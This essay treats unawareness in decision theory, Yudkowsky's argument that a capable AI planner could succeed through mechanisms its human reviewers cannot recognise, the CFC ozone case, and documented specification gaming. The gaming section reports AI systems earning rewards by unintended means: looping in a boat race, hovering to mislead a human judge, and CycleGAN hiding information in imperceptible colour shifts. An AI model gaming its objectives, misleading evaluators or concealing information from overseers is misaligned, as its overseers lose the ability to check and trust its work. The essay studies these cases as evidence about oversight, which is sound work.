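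In *Unawareness*, a survey of the economic literature, Schipper (2014) distinguishes risk, ambiguity and unawareness, which people often confuse. Under risk, a decision maker can list the relevant possibilities and assign them probabilities. Under ambiguity, she can list them but has trouble assigning the probabilities. Under unawareness, she doesn't have all the possibilities in mind. Widening the manager's range of forecasts treats unawareness as if it were risk.

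Evidence does not necessarily correct the mistake. Suppose the hospital adopts the plan and the wait falls to 30 weeks. The usual rule for learning from evidence, Bayes's theorem, moves probability between the hypotheses on a list, and it cannot add one. If the manager looks for an explanation inside his own graph, he has to solve the formula for c with r still at 80, and he will conclude that the clinic must have seen nearly 100 patients a week. He may then congratulate the staff. (A look at the appointment book would put him right about the staff, though not about the referrals.)

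The statistician G. A. Barnard pointed out to Leonard Savage, the founder of modern Bayesian decision theory, that probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility. For scientific hypotheses, that means listing every hypothesis that might explain the data, and Barnard thought it "just not true that we ever can". Their discussion was published in 1962 and reprinted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015).

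Savage's theory tells people to choose the action with the highest expected value given their probabilities, but Savage himself restricted it to what he called small worlds. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world, and complains that modern Bayesians apply it everywhere. Savage explained the distinction with two proverbs, which *Making decisions in large worlds* takes up: in a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large one there are bridges you cannot cross until you come to them.

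Tic-tac-toe is a small world by this standard. Chess is arguably a large one, because nobody can look at all of it, even though its rules are closed. Savage's distinction therefore covers both the Go teacher's kind of ignorance and the manager's, but only the manager's involves a missing channel.

### When "not listed" means "not there"

People who reason from an incomplete list usually treat it as complete. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) describes this assumption precisely, for programs that answer questions from a database recording only positive facts. An airline's database, for example, lists its flights and the cities they connect. If no entry shows that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, a traveller concludes that the flight does not.

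That conclusion does not follow by logic alone, because the database contains no statement that the flight goes elsewhere. The traveller needs an extra premise, which Reiter named the *closed-world assumption*. Under this assumption, the program takes a fact of this kind to be false if it cannot prove it from the database. Under the opposite, open-world assumption, the answer is unknown. Reiter was clear that anyone who makes the closed-world assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain.

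An airline can assume that a flight missing from its timetable doesn't exist, because it decides which flights to run. The manager makes the same assumption when he takes the missing arrow between the form and referrals to mean there is no effect, but nobody decided the hospital's causal links in advance.

Reiter also found that the closed-world assumption can contradict a sensible database. Suppose the manager has good reason to believe that the plan will leave ward A or ward B short of nurses, but cannot tell which. He can't prove that A will be short, so he must assume that it won't be. The same goes for B, so he must conclude that neither ward will be short, which contradicts what he already knew. Under the assumption, he can't consistently hold that there is a problem somewhere without knowing where. Reiter proved that such contradictions don't arise in a large class of databases that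 contain no alternatives of this sort.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, met the same difficulty in reasoning about action. A full statement of when a rowboat will get someone across a river must include that it has oars and rowlocks, that they are unbroken and that they fit each other. The *qualification problem* is that somebody can always think of another condition, however long the list. *Circumscription* illustrates it with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone who hears the puzzle proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. When told there is no bridge, he suggests a helicopter. When told the solution, he objects that the boat may leak.

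McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a formal rule for assuming that nothing prevents the boat from working except what follows from the known facts. A reasoner who later learns of a leak withdraws the conclusion that the boat works. Convention guarantees the assumption in a puzzle, but on a real river bank it is only a conjecture, which is how McCarthy wanted his rule to be read.

He also considered the reply that a bridge is merely improbable. He answered that people form the ordinary picture of the river before they have thought of a bridge or a sea monster, so they don't yet have a set of possibilities in which the bridge could have a low probability. The manager is at that stage with his referral form.

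### A theorem about unawareness

Economists met this problem when studying contracts, since two parties cannot write a clause about something neither has foreseen. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) take an example from Hart, in which a person building a house fails to foresee that city regulations will forbid his planned driveway. The same thing had happened to Hart with his own house.

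The usual model of knowledge in economics starts from a set Ω of states, each a full description of how the world might be. An event E is a set of states, namely those in which some statement is true. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E, and U(E) the set in which she is unaware of E. The symbol ¬ means "all the other states", ∅ is the empty set, and ⊆ means "is contained in". Dekel and colleagues imposed three conditions on unawareness:

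- *Plausibility*: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) and U(E) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(E)). An agent unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it.
- *KU introspection*: K(U(E)) = ∅. She never knows that she is unaware of E in particular.
- *AU introspection*: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

A fourth condition, *necessitation*, is a standard assumption about knowledge. K(Ω) = Ω means that the agent always knows whatever is true in every state. From these four conditions it follows that U(E) is empty for every E, so that the agent is never unaware of anything. Schipper's survey gives the proof in one line, which in separate steps runs as follows:

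1. U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)), by AU introspection.
2. U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))), by plausibility, applied to the event U(E).
3. K(U(E)) is empty, by KU introspection. So ¬K(U(E)) is the whole of Ω, and the right-hand side of step 2 is ¬K(Ω).
4. K(Ω) = Ω, by necessitation, so ¬K(Ω) is empty. U(E) lies inside it and must be empty too.

If the manager is unaware of E, the proposition that the form cuts referrals, he cannot know that he is unaware of it. He lacks this knowledge in every state, so by necessitation he knows that he lacks it. But then he is thinking about his own unawareness of E, which the other conditions forbid.

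Economists had hoped to avoid this by letting agents reason imperfectly. Dekel and colleagues test the idea on a version of the Sherlock Holmes story about the dog in the night. The house has had a human intruder, a canine intruder or none. A dog would bark at a human intruder and a cat would howl at a canine one, and Watson would understand either noise. When the house is silent, he fails to conclude that there was no intruder and still thinks all three cases are possible. He seems to be unaware of the human intruder, yet the definitions imply that he is aware of being unaware of that intruder, which is absurd.

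Dekel and colleagues explain that the states serve as both the analyst's descriptions of the world and the agent's. The manager's own states should contain nothing about the effect of forms on referrals, but in a model with a single set of states, he has to use the analyst's descriptions.

Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that the theorem does not refute the standard model, because an agent who is unaware of something violates necessitation, so nobody can use that condition against the model. Dekel and colleagues had partly addressed this objection by replacing necessitation with a weaker condition, that someone aware of an event knows the obvious truths about it, such as that it will either happen or not. But under this condition, an agent unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing. Rathke proposes a different revision that still allows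 for unawareness.

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, raise the more damaging objection that the proof needs the three conditions to hold in every state, including states that are in the model only to represent what the agent thinks possible. The arguments for the conditions support them only in states that describe situations the analyst means to model. Fritz and Lederman construct a three-state standard model in which the conditions hold in those states and the agent is unaware of something. They also prove a new impossibility result that avoids this objection, but it assumes that anyone aware of "p and q" is aware of p, and they doubt this for some kinds of awareness.

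Their distinction between those kinds is useful outside logic. A person may fail to attend to something she could easily think about, or she may lack the concepts to think about it at all. The manager's problem is inattention, so he will understand at once if somebody asks him whether the form might put doctors off. Dekel and colleagues mention a doctor of fifty years earlier who was unaware of AIDS. So short a question could not have helped her, because she lacked the concept.

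The theorem shows that an analyst who gives a reviewer a single list of states, and accepts the four conditions throughout, has already assumed that the reviewer has overlooked nothing. It does not prove that a reviewer can never receive a warning.

### Models with room for the unknown

One solution is to use several sets of states. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) introduced a model of this type, and Schipper's survey illustrates it with a firm worth $100 a share. The owner has thought of a lawsuit that would lower the price by $20, but not of an innovation that would raise it by $20. A potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. The model has four sets of states: one covers both the lawsuit and the innovation, two cover one each, and the last covers neither. The owner reasons within the set that covers only the lawsuit. Each state in the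 set that covers both has a counterpart there, which is the same state with the innovation left out.

The clinic fits this pattern. The analyst's states include appointments and referrals, while the manager's include only appointments. This lets the analyst describe the manager's unawareness without contradiction. But she has to know about the referrals to set up the model, and if she showed the manager the richer states, he would stop being unaware. The model is therefore useful for studying a reviewer from outside, but it doesn't help a reviewer who wonders what she herself has missed.

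*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) models a decision maker who allows for consequences she can't describe. She adds an entry, x, to her list of consequences to mean "none of the above". With two medicines and two known results, success and failure, each medicine can lead to success, failure or x, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 states. She can fully describe only the four that don't involve x. If she thinks an old medicine has no surprises left and a new one may have some, she can give the new one a higher probability of x. She also gives x a value, low if she fears the unknown and high if it excites her.

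McCarthy challenged his readers to express, in any formalism they liked, that besides the leak there is "something else wrong with the boat". An entry for "none of the above" is one way to do this, and it can affect a decision. Suppose the manager values the known effects of the plan at +12, the present situation at 0 and an unknown consequence at −100. He should approve the plan if the probability of the unknown consequence is below 12/112, or about 11%. If he values the unknown consequence at −1,000, the limit drops to about 1.2%.

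The reviewer has no good way to choose between these values, or to tell which side of the limit he is on. Karni and Vierø derive the probability and the value from a person's choices. They prove that someone whose preferences obey certain rules of consistency chooses as if she had such numbers, but the numbers may still be wrong. Experience is also an uncertain guide, because a discovery can shrink, enlarge or leave unchanged a person's sense of how much remains unknown. In their examples, mapping a new region of the Earth left less to explore, whereas discovering the structure of DNA opened up new questions.

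The entry x also stands for an unknown *consequence*. A wait of 30 weeks is a consequence the manager can describe, but he doesn't know the path to it. The extra entry therefore suits unforeseen side effects, such as a new kind of harm to patients, better than unforeseen ways of reaching a familiar outcome.

Philosophers of science represent unknown explanations with a *catch-all hypothesis*, an idea associated with the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony. It states that none of the listed hypotheses is true, and they give it a share of the probability so that the total is one. Updating that share on new evidence is difficult because Bayes's theorem requires the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true. Suppose the manager gives the catch-all 5%, and the wait then falls to 30 weeks, a result that had a probability of 0.1% under his own model. He must now estimate how probable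 that result was if something he had never thought of was at work. If he answers 1%, the catch-all rises to 34%, and if he answers 20%, it rises to 91%. Nothing he knows favours one answer over the other, because "something else" is not a definite account of the clinic from which he could forecast the wait.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, accept this and give the catch-all a set of probabilities rather than one. The manager could then report honestly that the chance of a missing explanation lies somewhere between 34% and 91%. That range might persuade him to try the plan for a month before adopting it, but he would not know from it to count the referrals. In their framework, when somebody proposes a new theory, the catch-all splits into that theory and a smaller remainder. Once a colleague suggests that the form is putting doctors off, the manager can give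 that idea its own probability, ask the doctors, and find out how many of the 23 missing patients a week needed to be seen.

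## The argument that a plan can work through mechanisms its reviewer would not recognise

The clinic manager needed only one question from a colleague to see how a long referral form could shorten his waiting list. But Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently capable planner might rely on a mechanism so far outside a reviewer's knowledge that she could read the complete plan and still expect it to fail.

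### Rich domains and the air conditioner

Yudkowsky calls a domain *rich* if it is too large to search fully and has no known mechanics that easily rule outcomes out. Whether a domain is rich therefore depends on the intelligence searching it. His examples range, from least to most rich, from tic-tac-toe as a set of logical rules, through chess and Go, to tic-tac-toe played in the real world, the human brain, the internet and the world as a whole. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks as richer than Go as a set of rules because its players can win by means outside the rules, just as a chess player can win by bribery.

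An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* if people cannot survey the strategies open to it, so that it may succeed with one they never imagined. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on a website about AI alignment to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives the chess computer Deep Blue as the classic example. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could play at least as well by making them. A program that is less competent than people can also surprise them if it searches an unfamiliar part of a rich domain. Superior intelligence is not always enough, however, since even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies.

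Deep Blue's opponents, like the Go teacher, knew the rules of the game but could not foresee all their consequences. In *strong uncontainability*, people don't know the rules themselves. The agent knows facts that people lack and uses them to form strategies that people would not expect to work even if they saw them. Arbital illustrates this with someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. He would understand a proposal to run river water over surfaces indoors. An air conditioner instead compresses a gas, which heats it, so that it loses heat to the air outside and turns to liquid. The liquid then evaporates at low pressure indoors, which makes it cold enough to take up heat from the room. He does not know how pressure affects temperature, or that electricity can drive a compressor, so a drawing of the machine would give him no reason to think it would cool anything.

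Yudkowsky has not set out his argument as a numbered list, but it needs four premises:

1. Usable mechanisms exist outside the reviewer's model.
2. A capable planner can find them.
3. Selecting plans for their effectiveness favours plans that use them.
4. Seeing the plan does not reveal them to the reviewer.

All four have to hold for the same mechanism. A historical case can provide very strong evidence for one and none for the other three, as happened with a new gas for refrigerators.

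### A refrigerant judged safe in 1930

Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on corrosive, poisonous gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, or on flammable ones. General Motors, which made refrigerators as well as cars, asked the chemist Thomas Midgley to find something better. In the radio talk *Twice in a Lifetime*, Kettering, the company's head of research, recalls the written specification that the gas must not burn, poison or irritate, and should not be expensive. It also had to boil at a suitable temperature.

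Midgley worked with his colleagues Albert Henne and Robert McNary. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, a promising boiling point listed in the literature for one compound was wrong. The compound actually boiled at −127.8°C, far too low to be useful. But the search led them to compounds of carbon with both fluorine and chlorine. The Belgian chemist Frédéric Swarts had studied a few of these decades earlier, but nobody had found a use for them. Calculations pointed to dichlorodifluoromethane, CCl₂F₂, whose toxicity was still unknown. It became the first of the *chlorofluorocarbons* (CFCs) to reach the market.

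To make it they needed antimony trifluoride, and Midgley bought several bottles, probably the whole supply in the United States, but only one was pure. Salem Press, another reference publisher, reports that the chemists used that one first by chance, and that the gas did not harm their test animals. The other bottles would also have given off toxic gases, and starting with one of them might have ended the project.

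The researchers then tested a range of related compounds for boiling point, flammability and toxicity, according to the magazine Invention & Technology. At a meeting of the American Chemical Society in 1930, Midgley breathed in the gas and blew out a candle with it. The US Bureau of Mines published its own toxicity study that year, and in December a joint company of General Motors and Du Pont began producing the gas under the name Freon. A later safety classification put it in the least toxic class, for substances that cause no injury at 20% of the air for two hours.

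These findings were correct and covered everything on the specification, but the harm came through a mechanism that was not on it. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock used a very sensitive instrument he had designed to detect CCl₃F, a related gas with no known natural source, in the atmosphere. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Sherwood Rowland names this discovery as the starting point of his work. He and Mario Molina, a young researcher in his laboratory in California, set out to find out what happens to such gases after people release them (Physics Today, 1995).

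Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks the molecules down, so over many years they drift up to the stratosphere, where a layer of ozone (O₃) absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. There the ultraviolet light is strong enough to split them:

- CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet light → CClF₂ + Cl
- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, the second and third reactions turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into ordinary oxygen and free the chlorine atom to repeat the cycle. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Chemists had only recently worked out a similar cycle for nitrogen oxides, which had raised fears about supersonic aircraft.

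Molina and Rowland published the mechanism in *Nature* in 1974, but hardly anyone noticed until a press conference that September. By then, CFCs were widely used in refrigeration and air conditioning, as the American Chemical Society's *Chlorofluorocarbons and Ozone Depletion* recounts. A year later, the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan warned that CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, a second mechanism of harm that the tests of 1930 had missed.

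Even a perfectly accurate summary of the plan to use CFCs in 1930 could not have warned anyone about ozone, because nobody knew of the danger. The chemists' model included the gas's stability, which they counted as a merit, but not how that stability allows the gas to carry chlorine into the stratosphere.

The case is strong evidence that large effects can occur for 44 years through mechanisms that competent reviewers have never considered. It supports the rest of Yudkowsky's argument less strongly. The damage to the ozone layer was a side effect, while the refrigerators cooled food by a process that engineers understood well. Midgley was also no better informed than the people who approved his gas, whereas strong uncontainability requires a planner who knows something that the reviewer does not.

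Defenders of ordinary review can reply that well-tested science rules out a great deal. Yudkowsky accepts this, and writes that chemistry is precise enough that no agent, however intelligent, should be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. Such limits hold even for designs that nobody has seen. An engineer can reject, without looking at the drawing, any machine that is said to keep a sealed, insulated room cold without moving heat out of it. But scientific laws seldom supply a list of the ways to reach an outcome that they allow. The reactions that destroy ozone, for example, broke no law known in 1930.

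### Whether a planner can find such a mechanism

Somebody has to discover a mechanism before a plan can deliberately rely on it, and discovery usually takes experiments. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* (2023) makes this objection to one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, in which an AI with internet access designs microscopic self-copying machines and has people build them without knowing what they are. The post argues that no amount of intelligence can replace missing data about how the parts of such machines behave. An engineer's new circuit board often works the first time, but only because other people have already studied every component on it. Physicists know the relevant laws, but nobody can use them to simulate a large system in full detail. The AI would therefore need good laboratories, many prototypes and detailed reports of how each one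 failed. The post concludes that people could delay this step by years if they wanted to.

Yudkowsky answered that the same reasoning, applied in 2008, would have led people to declare that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which is nothing like a superintelligence, did much of this by 2020. Another commenter objected that AlphaFold was unreliable for some regions of proteins and could not predict how proteins fold when they interact. AlphaFold 3 (2024) has since weakened the point about interactions. Still, AlphaFold learned from a large database of structures measured in laboratories over several decades. Its success is evidence that a planner can get far more out of existing measurements than experts expect, but not that a planner can do without measurements.

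Yudkowsky makes a bolder claim in *That Alien Message* (2008), a story in which people study a message sent by flickering stars. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, among its hypotheses by the third frame. The pseudonymous blogger titotal wrote a detailed reply to this passage. For an apple near the ground, Einstein's theory and Newton's differ by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam can record. Yudkowsky says only that the theory would be under consideration, perhaps behind Newton's. But a planner who wants to use a mechanism has to know that it is real, and could not learn this from three frames.

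The ozone case supports both sides. It depended on Lovelock's measurement, which nobody could have deduced. But once Molina and Rowland had that measurement, they worked out the threat from laboratory data and calculation, more than ten years before anyone reported the Antarctic ozone hole. In the invented clinic, the planning program needed no new experiment, because other clinics had in effect already run it and their records showed the effect of the form. The need for new experiments therefore protects a reviewer best where nobody has collected relevant data, as with novel machines, and least where organisations have recorded people's behaviour for years.

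Experiments also leave traces, such as orders for equipment and failed prototypes, that a reviewer might notice. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a reply to the book that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2025, adds that a planner who experiments in the real world has to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems, whose feedback would constrain it and whose complexity would limit its foresight. These traces and constraints make a secret discovery harder, but people who see the experiments may still not understand what the planner has learned, particularly if it presents the experiments as something else. The nanobot post allows for such concealment in the long run, but argues that unrelated experiments would not yield the very specific data the AI needs.

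### Whether selection favours unfamiliar mechanisms

A planner that can use unfamiliar mechanisms will not necessarily use one in its best plan. If 5 out of 100 candidate plans use a mechanism missing from the reviewer's model, and those 5 are as effective on average as the rest and no more variable, the most effective plan has a 5% chance of being one of them.

Selecting the best plan favours unfamiliar plans when their effects vary more widely. Suppose that the effects of all 100 plans follow bell curves with the same average, but that the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 2 for the 5 unfamiliar plans and 1 for the other 95. The probability that the best plan is an unfamiliar one then rises from 5% to about 44%. These numbers are invented, and whether real plans behave like this is an empirical question. A planner usually selects on its own forecasts, however, and if its forecasts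 for unfamiliar mechanisms vary widely only because they are inaccurate, it will tend to pick plans that it has overrated.

Many very effective plans also use ordinary means. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* (2025) gives the example of Chris Voss, a hostage negotiator who persuaded two armed bank robbers over the phone to surrender. Everyone knows that talking can change a person's mind, but Voss was unusually good at it. The post is meant as a warning about what AI could achieve, but it also suggests that a planner might have little need for unknown mechanisms. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* describes a much larger change that anyone can also follow. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks.

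A plan of this kind can still do great harm, and a reviewer can still misjudge it, for instance by underestimating how persuasive a speaker is. In that case, her model already contains the relevant link but gives it the wrong strength. A good summary can help her correct this by describing what to look at in terms she already understands.

### Whether seeing the plan is enough

Arbital qualifies the air-conditioner example by noting that the person from the eleventh century sees only a sketch, and nobody runs the machine or explains how it works. If he stood in the cooled room, he would know that the machine worked, even if he didn't know why. An explanation could begin with things he can feel, such as the warmth of a pump after someone has squeezed air in it and the chill of liquid drying on his skin. A teacher could probably teach him the whole cycle within a few weeks. On this view, teaching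 could close the gap, but it is harder to say how much of that teaching a plan summary could provide.

Both remedies are better at showing a reviewer how a plan achieves its goal than at revealing its side effects. In 1931, an air conditioner filled with Freon would have passed any demonstration, and an engineer could have correctly explained every stage of its cooling. The reviewer would have understood how it cooled the room but would not have learned that Freon damages the ozone layer.

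Yudkowsky asks whether some mechanisms might be impossible to explain to people, as an air conditioner is to a chimpanzee. Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) uses the same comparison to answer people who dismiss predictions about superintelligence as physically impossible. A chimpanzee that has climbed a tree to escape from humans may feel safe because it could never predict ladders or helicopters. The comparison illustrates overconfidence, but it doesn't establish how people would compare with a future planner, because the person from the eleventh century, unlike the chimpanzee, could be taught how a helicopter works.

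Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, gives two reasons to think that people, like the chimpanzee, may be unable to understand some of reality. The first is that brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given humans little more intelligence than they needed to survive as hunters and gatherers, and there is no reason to expect this to be enough to understand everything. The second is statistical. Every other species is unable to grasp some part of science, and only the human case is unknown. Laplace's law of succession, a simple rule for predicting the next case from earlier ones, puts the probability that humans share this limitation at (n + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of other species, which is almost 1 when n is in the billions.

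Wolpert calls the second argument crude. It treats humans as one more species drawn from the same population, although only humans have produced the science he uses to judge the others. The argument from energy is more persuasive, but its conclusion is that some truths may lie beyond human understanding. That would be a problem for a reviewer only if a planner could use those truths. No such case is known, and people might not be able to recognise one if it existed.

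There is better evidence for a weaker form of the premise, in which the reviewer could easily understand the mechanism but does not notice it when examining the plan. One example is a portable air conditioner that the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth described in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022), which buyers had rated 4.7 out of 5 stars on average. It takes air from the room, heats part of it and blows that part out of the window through a single hose. Warm air from outside then leaks in through every gap to replace it. A second hose, which draws the air to be heated from outdoors, avoids this. The official efficiency rating barely reflects the problem because, as Wentworth points out in *Preregistration*, 80% of its weight goes to conditions in which the air outside is only 3°F (1.6°C) warmer than the air inside.

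He then tested one of these machines with and without a cardboard second hose, having first recorded what he expected. His measure was how much cooler the room was than the air outside. He predicted an improvement of at least 50% and most likely about 100%, while Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, predicted 33–43%. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports the outcome:

| Fan | One hose | Two hoses | Improvement |
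|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| High | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |

Both predictions failed. But the room was already 13.1°F cooler than outdoors with the air conditioner off, so much of the difference had nothing to do with the machine. Wentworth compared the room's temperature with that of the switched-off test and found that two hoses cooled it about twice as well as one on the high setting, though he warned that he had not planned this analysis in advance. It was also cooler outside during the switched-off test. Subtracting 13.1°F from both indoor-outdoor differences on the high setting roughly allows for this and gives 5.6°F and 9.1°F, a ratio of about 1.6.

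Commenters replied that the single-hose machine had cooled the room to a comfortable temperature, that two-hose models were on sale, and that manufacturers face costs outsiders do not see. Buyers may therefore have made a reasonable choice. But they could not have learned about the leak from the ratings, and most of them could have understood it from a one-sentence explanation.

Wentworth later built a general claim on cases like this. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he writes that if he studied the goods in his house closely, he would find that most have flaws he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. He thinks people who delegate research to AI will likewise miss flaws in the results, whereas Christiano, as Wentworth reads him, expects checking to be easy in general. Several commenters disputed this reading. The usual claim is that checking a solution is easier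 than producing one, which can be true even when checking is hard. For example, a buyer can find out whether a chair is comfortable far more easily than she can build one.

Wentworth answered that one property that is both essential and hard to check is enough to cause a problem. A buyer can easily judge the chair's comfort in the shop, but the sore neck comes months later and the buyer may never connect it with the chair. This is a good answer where a single failure would be disastrous. Where failures are small and people can correct them, the commenters' point is enough to justify delegation, and Wentworth has not said how many goods are of each kind.

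### The probability of one third

Yudkowsky gives two general reasons to expect strong uncontainability. First, some domains are complicated and only partly known, such as human psychology, where the tricks people have discovered often came as a surprise. Second, people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, although humans were the same species in both. He weighs these reasons against the domains that people know well, such as chemistry, and an argument from the *Fermi paradox*, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel, their absence would be even harder to explain, so that absence is weak evidence that no agent can do such things.

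The historical reason is less direct than it looks. People in the twentieth century invented air conditioning by drawing on many generations of experiments run since the tenth century, not by thinking harder about the facts available in the tenth. A planner that works from today's data lacks the results of the next thousand years of experiments.

Yudkowsky also proposes that people should assign a probability of at least one third to being unable to contain any superintelligence cognitively, unless its options are as limited as those of a system that only reports whether a mathematical statement follows from standard axioms. He uses this figure to make precise the vague claim that almost all real-world domains are, or might be, rich. He does not derive it from data or from the considerations on his list, and he marks the page as work in progress.

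The figure covers every kind of cognitive uncontainability, including Deep Blue's. Strong uncontainability is a special case, so it can be no more probable and could be much less so. A reader could accept the one-third figure and still think it very unlikely that a planner would use a mechanism she could not recognise as a way to succeed even if it were described to her.

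## What specification gaming shows about unmodelled channels

AI researchers have kept a record of systems that scored well in ways nobody wanted, and it is the closest thing to data on Yudkowsky's estimate of one third. *Specification gaming*, which many researchers call reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving what its author intended. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples by 2020. In each, a designer expected a system to earn its score in one way and it did so in another, so the designer was much like a reviewer surprised by a mechanism missing from their model.

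However, some examples don't involve an unmodelled channel, because the designer understood how the system's actions affected the score but scored the wrong thing. The examples are therefore more useful when sorted by what the designer failed to model.

### A familiar mechanism and a badly described goal

Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which trial and error strengthens whatever behaviour raises a numerical reward. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. Stacking the red block raised this face one block's height above the table, but so did turning the block upside down on the table. Flipping the block earned about as much as stacking it and was much easier, so the arm learned to flip it.

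The designers knew that blocks can be turned over. Their mistake was in the description of the goal, which should also have required the red block to be upright and lined up with the top of the blue one.

The same is true of a boat in the racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, and researchers used the points as the reward because they assumed that a boat with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the boat found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, but scored on average 20% more than human players. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection that includes the five-in-a-row memory crash, reproduces the researchers' account.

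Designers can sometimes rule out such loops without foreseeing them. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, which means rewarding a system for intermediate steps. They note that this can change the best strategy unless the extra reward is "potential-based". In the simplest form, the designer assigns each position s a number Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the course, and the extra reward for each move is Φ(new position) − Φ(old position). If the boat returns to where it started, its extra reward totals Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0, regardless of what the lagoon contains.

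### A wrong simulator

Lehman and colleagues describe how Robert Feldt used artificial evolution in 1997 to design software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Feldt's simulator gave high scores for low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. He expected slow progress, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

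Feldt could find no fault in the evolutionary program, so he suspected the simulator. It stored forces as numbers of limited size, and a number that was too large rolled over to zero. If the limit were 65,535, for example, the simulator would record a force of 65,536 as 0. Evolution had favoured software that braked with enormous force, which the simulator sometimes recorded as no force. The unmodelled channel here was a familiar variable, force, pushed outside the range over which the model held.

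William Punch and a group of physicists had a similar problem when they searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms, but the search placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected the model, the search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

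Karl Sims's simulated swimming creatures exploited a subtler error. His simulator advanced time in short steps of length h by the Euler method, which treats speed and acceleration as constant during each step. The error is easiest to see for a weight on a spring, with position x, speed v and a rate of oscillation ω. The method calculates

- new x = x + h·v
- new v = v − h·ω²·x

The weight's energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². Putting the new values into this expression gives

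new energy = (1 + h²ω²) × old energy.

The simulated spring gains a little energy at every step, whereas a real one would gain none. If hω is 0.01, the gain over 100 steps is 1%. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast, its energy grows to 2.7 times its initial value over the same number of steps. The method was therefore adequate for ordinary movement, and Sims had no trouble until creatures evolved that twitched small body parts very quickly. Errors of this general kind gave them energy from nothing, and they swam at unrealistic speeds.

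### A misled evaluator

A designer who finds it hard to write down a goal can ask people to judge the results instead. In a 2017 experiment, a person repeatedly chose which of two short clips showed a simulated robot hand coming closer to grasping an object. A program learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. But the person saw the scene from a single camera, which made depth hard to judge. A hand hovering between the camera and the object appeared to be holding the object, so training reinforced the hovering. The researchers' model did not include the way the hand's position in front of the camera could affect the person's choice. They solved the problem by adding visual cues for depth.

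Automatic evaluators have similar weaknesses. CycleGAN, a system that translates between two kinds of image, had to turn an aerial photograph into a map and the map back into the photograph. Its score depended partly on how closely the reconstructed photograph matched the original. An ordinary map doesn't contain enough detail for this, so the network learned to hide the missing detail in the map as colour variations too faint for people to see. In one case, a white roof with a pattern of black dots became a plain grey patch on the map, and the dots reappeared in the reconstructed photograph.

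### What a truthful summary would have told the designers

Suppose someone had watched each system without knowing why it scored so well, and had sent the designer a short, truthful account of its method.

| Case | What the account would have described | Would it have warned the designer? |
|---|---|---|
| Lego block | Turning the red block upside down on the table | Yes |
| Boat race | Circling to hit the same three targets, without finishing | Yes |
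| Aircraft brake | Braking with enormous force | Yes, but not about the overflow |
| Carbon atoms | Placing every atom on one point | Yes |
| Swimming creature | Twitching small body parts very quickly | Probably not |
| Robot hand | Hovering in front of the object without touching it | Yes |
| Photograph and map | Drawing a map, then redrawing the photograph from it | No |

An engineer told about the aircraft brake would have asked how such a violent stop could leave the pilot unharmed, and could have rejected the design without finding the overflow. The swimming creature is harder to catch. Many microscopic animals do swim by beating tiny hairs, so the account would have sounded like a success unless it mentioned the speed. The account of CycleGAN describes exactly what the designers had asked for.

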